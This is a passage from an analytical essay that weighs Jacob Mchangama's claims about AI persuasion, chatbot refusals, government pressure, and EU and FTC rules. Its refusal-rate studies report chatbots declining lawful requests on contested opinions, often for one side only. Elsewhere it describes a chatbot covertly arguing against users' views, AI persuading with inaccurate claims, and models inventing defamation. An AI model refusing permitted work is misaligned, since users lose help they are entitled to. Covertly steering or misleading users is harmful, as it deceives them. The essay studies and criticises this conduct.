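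The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI systems by 21.3 pence.

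The AI systems apparently won by producing more text. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

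These findings weaken Mchangama's assurance that mainly a partisan fringe is at risk. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with conspiracy theories. In that study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage.

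However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

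The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that an AI can change many people's minds when they argue with it. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also admit that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce without paying people to take part.

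The covert experiment helps Mchangama's case more than the other one does. It supports his view that stray political messages have little effect, and it counts against the fear that a company could secretly change its users' views. But it tested only one policy for eight weeks. A 1-point shift could decide a close election if it carried over into votes, and nobody yet knows what effect years of slanted answers on many subjects would have.

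### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Campaigns could use these stronger systems in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7 percent replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters texted.

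The reply rate is better evidence than the election result. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and advertisements made with AI lack the back-and-forth that worked in the experiments. The reply rate directly measures the difficulty of getting anyone's attention, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers a harder problem than persuasion itself. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign manager but would hardly transform campaigning.

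Propaganda can also work without changing anyone's mind. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University professors describe their study of a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and used influencers to spread them. One story was that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, the researchers could count the posts that came from the story. They tracked 11 such stories. In the week after it appeared, the average story made up about 8 percent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X.

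This is a problem for Mchangama because the studies he relies on mostly measure attitudes and votes. A campaign that gets people to argue about jewellery for a week has achieved something even if nobody believes the story. Posts debunking the story also draw attention to it, so his preferred remedy of answering bad speech with more speech could help the propagandist here. But the campaign depended on human influencers, so although it shows what disinformation can do, it doesn't show how much AI adds.

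His evidence also comes mainly from rich democracies, and a calm election in Denmark or France is weak evidence about a country at war. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), examines Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and weak institutions may leave the public more exposed. They too find no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are running influence operations at scale, though they warn that the necessary technology is advancing quickly.

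### Does the analogy with past panics hold?

New media have sometimes done terrible harm. Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus Maleficarum*, first printed in 1486, taught readers how to identify and prosecute witches. In 1994 a Rwandan radio station urged its listeners to kill Tutsi, a case Mchangama brings up. Anyone who had dismissed a warning about that station as another panic over radio would have been wrong.

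Mchangama's best reply is that in both cases the authorities were on the side of the harmful message. Kramer opened his book with a decree supporting the prosecution of witches by Innocent VIII, the same pope who ordered a stop to "pernicious writing" in 1487. The Rwandan station had close ties to the ruling circle. Censors working for these authorities would have had little wish to stop either message. This is a good reason not to trust governments with the power to censor, but anyone who makes this argument accepts that the danger was real.

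AI also differs from earlier media because it can write messages as well as carry them, whereas Gutenberg's press could only print what Luther had written. Propagandists have always needed people to write for them, and AI removes much of that need. Defenders of the analogy can answer that readers' attention has always been scarcer than writers, and AI does not increase it. AI can also argue for the truth. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of the AI's false arguments, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

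Mchangama's theory handles another difference less well. He describes elite panic as fear of newcomers who gain a voice, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI could give more influence to governments, large companies and rich campaigns, and to the developers who decide what their systems will argue for. They add that cheap AI could also help small charities and activists compete. Someone who fears better-funded government propaganda is not looking down on the masses, so the history of gatekeepers who did is little help in judging whether that fear is reasonable.

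The fear of AI could exactly resemble earlier fears and still be correct. A warning can be right even if the person giving it is self-interested and many earlier warnings were wrong. The resemblance can at most lower our initial confidence. If most earlier alarms over new media were exaggerated, it is sensible to ask for evidence before believing the next. But to know how many were exaggerated, we would need to list the predictions made about each medium, including those that came true, and score them. Mchangama's book covers only selected episodes, so we cannot calculate that rate from it. Direct evidence about AI, once it exists, should count for more than any parallel with the printing press.

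His advice about remedies depends less on the analogy. In an October 2026 interview, ECPS's *Liberal Institutions Are Becoming Increasingly Illiberal in Their Attempts to Fight Populism* (2026), he calls government control "a cure worse than the disease" and recommends transparency and more power for users. This approach has some experimental support. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it intends to persuade them. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short lesson about AI persuasion also offers some protection. Neither measure bans speech, but a covert propagandist will not voluntarily disclose that a chatbot is meant to persuade.

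### Is it only the elite that worries?

In the same interview Mchangama says that liberal institutions have answered "mistrust from the demos with mistrust of the demos", meaning the people. But his own think tank, The Future of Free Speech, found in a survey that ordinary people also favour limits on AI content. Other research suggests they dislike AI persuasion in particular. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and respondents judged the contact more harshly when it came from a chatbot than from a person.

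Mchangama could say that the public learned this fear from politicians and newspapers, but he would need surveys showing that public concern rose after their warnings and rose most among people who had heard them. His own view that people are intolerant by default offers a simpler explanation, which is that people of every rank may want to restrict speech that frightens them. If so, elites' loss of their role as gatekeepers explains much less of the alarm than the term "elite panic" implies, and elites differ from the public mainly in their power to turn a shared fear into law.

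Limits on AI content can be popular and still be unwise, because people who tell a pollster they want them do not have to say who should decide what is false or consider what a government they oppose would do with the power. But officials who propose such limits can fairly say they are doing what many voters want, and Mchangama cannot answer them by pointing to their motives alone.

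## Chatbot refusals and government pressure on AI answers, 2024 to 2026

Mchangama's second argument against limits on AI content, even popular ones, is that controls companies and governments adopt out of fear of AI can become a means of censorship. He and the computer scientist Jules White made this case in *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, a February 2024 article for Time.

Mchangama and White's main example is Lenny Bruce, an American comedian of the 1950s and 1960s who was convicted of obscenity for his profane routines and posthumously pardoned in 2003. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Gemini both called Bruce groundbreaking. But when they asked for examples of how he had pushed the boundaries of free speech, both chatbots refused, so a user could not judge from the answers why he mattered. Gemini's stated reason was that his words could harm some audiences without careful framing.

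Mchangama and White admit that people could find much of the missing material with a search. Journalists at Quartz ran their own tests that year and also found that many chatbots withheld information available through a simple Google search. Mchangama and White worried more about what would happen once companies built the same systems into search, word processing and email, as Microsoft and Google were already doing. Refusals built into every tool people use to find and write text would be harder to get around than refusals in a chat window, which people can easily avoid.

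### The word processor that refuses

In First Amendment Watch's *Vanderbilt's Jacob Mchangama on the First Amendment Implications of Generative AI*, an interview about the Time article, Mchangama questions how different a chatbot is from Microsoft Word. Word and email already help people write and spread falsehoods and hate speech much faster. Yet he thinks most people would be "creeped out" if Word stopped them from writing certain things, or if Outlook refused to send a file that broke its content policy. Google already uses AI to filter spam out of Gmail, and he fears it could filter out messages about elections or minorities the same way.

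The comparison between chatbots and word processors works well once a text is finished. A draft in a chat window, like a draft in Word, reaches nobody else until the user sends or posts it. Laws against fraud and harassment apply at that point, whichever program produced the words. This is why Mchangama finds it ironic that chatbots had stricter rules than social media, where posts go straight to an audience.

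The comparison with Word works less well for how the text is produced. Word supplies none of the content, whereas a chatbot can supply facts, arguments and instructions that its user did not have, and the user may not know when they are false. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) makes this distinction when it contrasts AI with the scribe, the printing press and the radio, which all depended on people for their content. Mchangama also wants chatbots to refuse help with biological weapons, a restriction that nobody asks of Word and that makes sense only if a chatbot contributes something of its own.

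A chatbot's refusal also leaves its user free to write the post unaided, as a ghostwriter's refusal would. The scenario that the Time article warns about would occur only if a company applied its chatbot's rules to sentences that people had written themselves. Mchangama and White acknowledge that Word and Gmail did not do this in 2024, and they hope it never happens.

### The first tests of chatbots

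Mchangama wrote the 2024 report with Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech. They reviewed the rules of six companies: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI. They judged these rules against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information. Article 19 allows a restriction only if the rule is clear, serves a recognised aim such as public health, and goes no further than necessary. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accept that the Covenant does not bind private companies, but they think companies should take it into account.

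All six companies fell short. Only Cohere defined misinformation, and its definition covered "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures", which, according to the paper, could protect an official line. None of the companies specified exactly which groups its ban on hate speech protected.

The researchers then submitted the same 28 prompts once to each company's chatbot in January 2024. Ten prompts asked for the arguments behind a contested opinion, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. The subjects included abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. They discarded the results for Cohere's chatbot, which often argued the opposite of what they had asked for. The other five refused an average of 41 percent of the prompts. AI21's chatbot complied with 93 percent, ChatGPT with 71, Gemini and Inflection's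 Pi with 46 each, and Anthropic's Claude with 36. Claude wrote none of the Facebook posts.

The refusals also favoured some opinions over others. Four of the five chatbots would write a post supporting transgender women playing in women's tournaments, but none would write one opposing it. The results on banning abortion were equally one-sided. Three chatbots would argue that COVID-19 had not leaked from a laboratory but would not argue that it had. These results are more troubling than the overall refusal rate because a user who asked for only one side would not notice the difference.

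The written rules were a poor guide to what the chatbots did. AI21's policy, reproduced in The Future of Free Speech's *Annex I, II, III* (2024), banned hate speech and misinformation without defining either, yet its chatbot refused the fewest prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one of the 28 prompts as a breach of the company's policies, but ChatGPT refused eight.

Mchangama has since given a different number of prompts, 268, in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article for FIRE, an American free speech group where he is a senior fellow, and in the Big Think video *Even AI is self-censoring. Here's why that matters*. This is probably a slip for 168, since giving 28 prompts to six chatbots makes 168, of which the report scored 140.

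The think tank repeated the test in 2025. In the FIRE article, Mchangama says refusals fell from more than 40 percent to about 25 percent, but these figures seem to cover different sets of chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt (2025) reported in April that chatbots had answered 74 percent of prompts, up from 51 percent. The 51 percent matches the 2024 average for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies tested in both years. Their refusals therefore fell from 49 to 26 percent, a bigger drop than Mchangama's figures suggest. When xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were included, chatbots answered 85 percent of prompts.

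The Time article had warned of "ever more restrictive guardrails", but these companies' chatbots became less restrictive over the next fourteen months, possibly because of competition, public criticism or the change of government in Washington. Mchangama and White had mistaken the early faults of a new technology for a trend, an error Mchangama often finds in other people's warnings.

### The October 2025 report

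In October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues published a larger study, *That Violates My Policies*. One of its two rankings compares how far the laws of five countries and the European Union protect speech produced with AI. The United States came first with 93.8 percent and the EU second with 91.3, followed by Brazil, South Korea and India. China came last with 12 percent, because it requires AI systems to conform to "socialist core values".

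The other ranking scores eight AI models and the companies behind them on 27 questions about topics such as usage rules, training, transparency and support for many languages. The researchers let the companies comment on the findings. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, came first with 65 percent of the possible points, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came last with 22 percent. No company meaningfully disclosed its training data.

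One part of the score came from a new test, in which each model received 64 prompts on lawful but contested subjects.

| Model | Facebook posts written | All prompts answered | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85% | 91% | 46% |
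| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 40% | 53% | not tested |

Every model that refused anything, except DeepSeek's, refused to write posts more often than it refused to explain arguments. Only the two Chinese models ever refused to explain an argument, and every such refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs. This is the clearest evidence in the report that a government's censorship can reach users through a chatbot.

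The comparison with 2024 is rougher, because the researchers used more prompts and reached the models through a programming interface instead of the public website. They also chose the subjects themselves, wrote only in English and submitted each prompt once. But Google's and Anthropic's rates roughly doubled, a change too large to dismiss as noise.

A model can score 100 percent on this test and still be biased, because an answer counted as acceptable even when the chatbot added counterarguments. In the 2024 test, Pi used 55 words to explain why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments and 92 words to rebut them, and this counted as a success. The test also could not detect opinions that a chatbot volunteers, and a company can use these to influence what people read without refusing any request. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, who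 wrote another chapter of the 2025 report, recall that an earlier version of Grok, the chatbot that topped the ranking, had made unprompted arguments about "white genocide" in South Africa after a change to its standing instructions.

### Pressure from officials

According to the 2024 report, vague rules also make a company more vulnerable to jawboning (informal pressure by officials on private companies to suppress speech), because it has no clear policy to point to. Mchangama describes one case in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*. Google's open model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and about a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained at a Senate hearing that AI models sometimes invent things, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google disabled consumer access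 to Gemma the next day.

Blackburn was a victim of false statements as well as a powerful official, and Google might have withdrawn Gemma without any pressure. But she demanded much more than a correction, and users lost access to everything else the model could do. An Indian case in the FIRE article supports Mchangama's argument better. Gemini had answered that some experts called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, and the Indian government accused Google of breaking the law. The answer only reported what critics thought, so the government was objecting to political criticism. Google then restricted factual answers about Modi for much of 2024.

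American law offers companies some protection. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general threatened AI companies over chatbot answers that were unflattering to Donald Trump. Two First Amendment experts quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) said the companies had a strong legal position because of *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision against officials who coerce private businesses to punish speech. But a company has to be willing to go to court, and withdrawing a product is often cheaper. Mchangama's think tank ranked the United States first despite this pressure, which suggests that a ranking of laws is a poor measure of informal pressure.

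Pressure in one country can also affect users elsewhere because, as Calvet-Bademunt (2026) points out in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, many companies apply the same policies worldwide. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested this by asking AI models for flyers and poems criticising various governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the board reports that the models refused 14 percent of requests about governments that permit such criticism and 34 percent of requests about those that restrict it. The board could not determine the cause. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports suggestions that the models had absorbed bias from their training data or that companies had weighed their legal risks. If the training data is responsible, censorship can spread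 without any official making a threat.

### The Dutch warning and the Federal Trade Commission

In October 2025, eight days before national elections, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for advice. It had tested four and called them "unreliable and clearly biased". AFP's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the chatbots often recommended the same two parties, whatever the user asked. The regulator also suggested that such advice might breach the EU's AI Act and sent its findings to the European Commission.

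In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) compare the Dutch warning with the Trump administration's campaign against left-leaning AI. They argue that in both cases officials are complaining that chatbots do not produce the political content the officials think they should. Europeans read partisan newspapers that urge them to vote a certain way, so they ask why a chatbot should have to be more neutral, and how anyone could measure its neutrality objectively.

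The newspaper comparison is weaker than it looks, because readers usually know a paper's politics, whereas someone who tells a chatbot their opinions expects advice based on them. The regulator could test whether the advice reflects those opinions without deciding which party deserved to win. If very different voters receive the same recommendation, the product does not work. Warning the public about a faulty product is also much milder than banning it. Mchangama's objection is stronger against the suggestion that the AI Act might make such advice illegal.

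On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on what it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a presidential order had told the agency to address cases where developers change their models' answers to comply with state laws. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the FTC's reasoning that, because companies advertise their models as giving the best answer they can, steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can count as deception.

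Mchangama's think tank, The Future of Free Speech, opposed a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that would make liability depend on whether AI answers reflect "ideological objectives". The proposal does not define that term, so the agency would have to decide what is true on contested questions. In *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the think tank's senior legal fellow, Ashkhen Kazaryan, argues that AI answers are protected expression and that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training material and shape a model's behaviour. She expects companies to adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power, even though the statement would not be binding. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also called for the proposal's withdrawal in a comment it describes on its website.

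The FTC's concern about undisclosed steering resembles Mchangama's complaint that guardrails insert hidden bias. Requiring companies to disclose how they steer answers would partly address both. He and the agency disagree over whether officials should decide which answer was correct to begin with.

### European rules

Mchangama objects mainly to the AI Act's requirement that makers of powerful models reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on "society as a whole". A voluntary code meant to clarify this requirement lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content among the possible risks. He and Calvet-Bademunt fear that such terms could cover lawful opinions on immigration, Gaza or gender identity. They also cite the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, which has similar provisions. European officials threatened to shut down platforms during riots in France, and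 warned Musk over an interview with Trump during the 2024 American election. Because these were threats rather than penalties, they are better evidence of informal government pressure than of what the law requires.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, but those duties are separate from the systemic-risk duties that Mchangama criticises.

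Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt want the EU to narrow or remove the systemic-risk provisions. Narrowing them would fit Mchangama's other views better than removing them, because they also cover dangers he wants companies to prevent, such as help with making chemical and biological weapons. The two also ask what a less liberal government could do with such vague powers, and point to a Turkish court that partly blocked Grok in July 2025 over answers that insulted President Erdoğan. Keck's charge of false equivalence applies here too, since Turkey's courts are not the EU's. But the wording of a law matters most when the people applying it change, and the EU would lose little by making the wording clearer.

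### The limits he accepts

Mchangama accepts guardrails that stop chatbots from helping with biological and chemical weapons or producing child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images, real or fake. In the FIRE article he calls his general approach "user empowerment". Under it, the law should punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment, but should not stop AI from discussing controversial politics. He rejects "preemptive safetyism", which blocks speech before anyone has created it. His exceptions also block speech in advance, but only in narrow categories where the harm is grave and the material has little value as opinion.

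His position on labels for AI content is less clear. He favours transparency in general, but the FIRE article groups laws requiring disclosure of deepfakes with laws requiring their removal, and treats both as part of a rush to regulate.

He also told First Amendment Watch that companies have the right to adopt whatever guardrails they want. He therefore criticizes their refusals to persuade them to change, and does not ask the state to make chatbots answer. He hopes that competition, especially from open models that anyone can download and modify, will protect users by preventing any single company from becoming a choke point. But people who can modify a model can also remove the guardrails that Mchangama supports. The 2024 report mentions this danger and notes that experts disagree about how large it is. Releasing a model openly also does not guarantee that it will support open debate,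 since the two lowest-ranked models of 2025, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, were available to download.

Mchangama told First Amendment Watch that the fear of AI outstripping human intelligence seems "very different" from concerns about disinformation or hate speech, and the 2024 report says that any risks to human existence "should also be firmly tackled". His warnings about elite panic over speech are therefore not an argument against safety rules for superhuman AI.

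### Liability for false and harmful answers

The best argument for holding AI companies liable starts from the fact that a chatbot, unlike Word, can produce statements that no user wrote, as Gemma did when it generated false stories about Blackburn. If the company is not responsible for such a falsehood, the victim may have nobody to sue. The company is also best placed to prevent a repetition, and the prospect of paying damages would give it a reason to do so.

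American law may already make developers liable for what their models write. Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post, might not cover text that a company's own model composes. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite legal scholars who think it does not, except where a model merely reproduces existing material. The think tank's FTC comment unintentionally strengthens the case for liability. If a model's answers reflect its developer's editorial judgment, the developer looks more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, than a maker of word processors.

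Mchangama admits that he has no great answer on defamation. When First Amendment Watch asked him about a Georgia radio host who had sued OpenAI for libel, he said it might matter whether a reasonable reader would see that the statement was false. He also distinguished a single error from a falsehood that the chatbot repeats to everyone who asks about the same person. He urged people to be sceptical and check what chatbots tell them, which is good advice for users but does little for someone a chatbot has defamed if their employer or neighbours do not check.

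Mchangama's best reply is that a company afraid of lawsuits will refuse too much. The safest way to avoid libelling anyone is to say nothing critical about any living person, and politicians would benefit most from that silence. A narrower rule could reduce this problem by making a company liable only if its model kept repeating a falsehood after the victim reported it. This would fit his distinction between a single error and a persistent one, but it would not undo the damage from the first answer.

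Other lawsuits concern harm to the users themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. FIRE filed a brief arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, because officials could otherwise dictate chatbots' answers. But constitutional protection does not rule out all liability. American courts treat newspaper articles as protected speech and still award damages for libel, and they could treat AI answers the same way.
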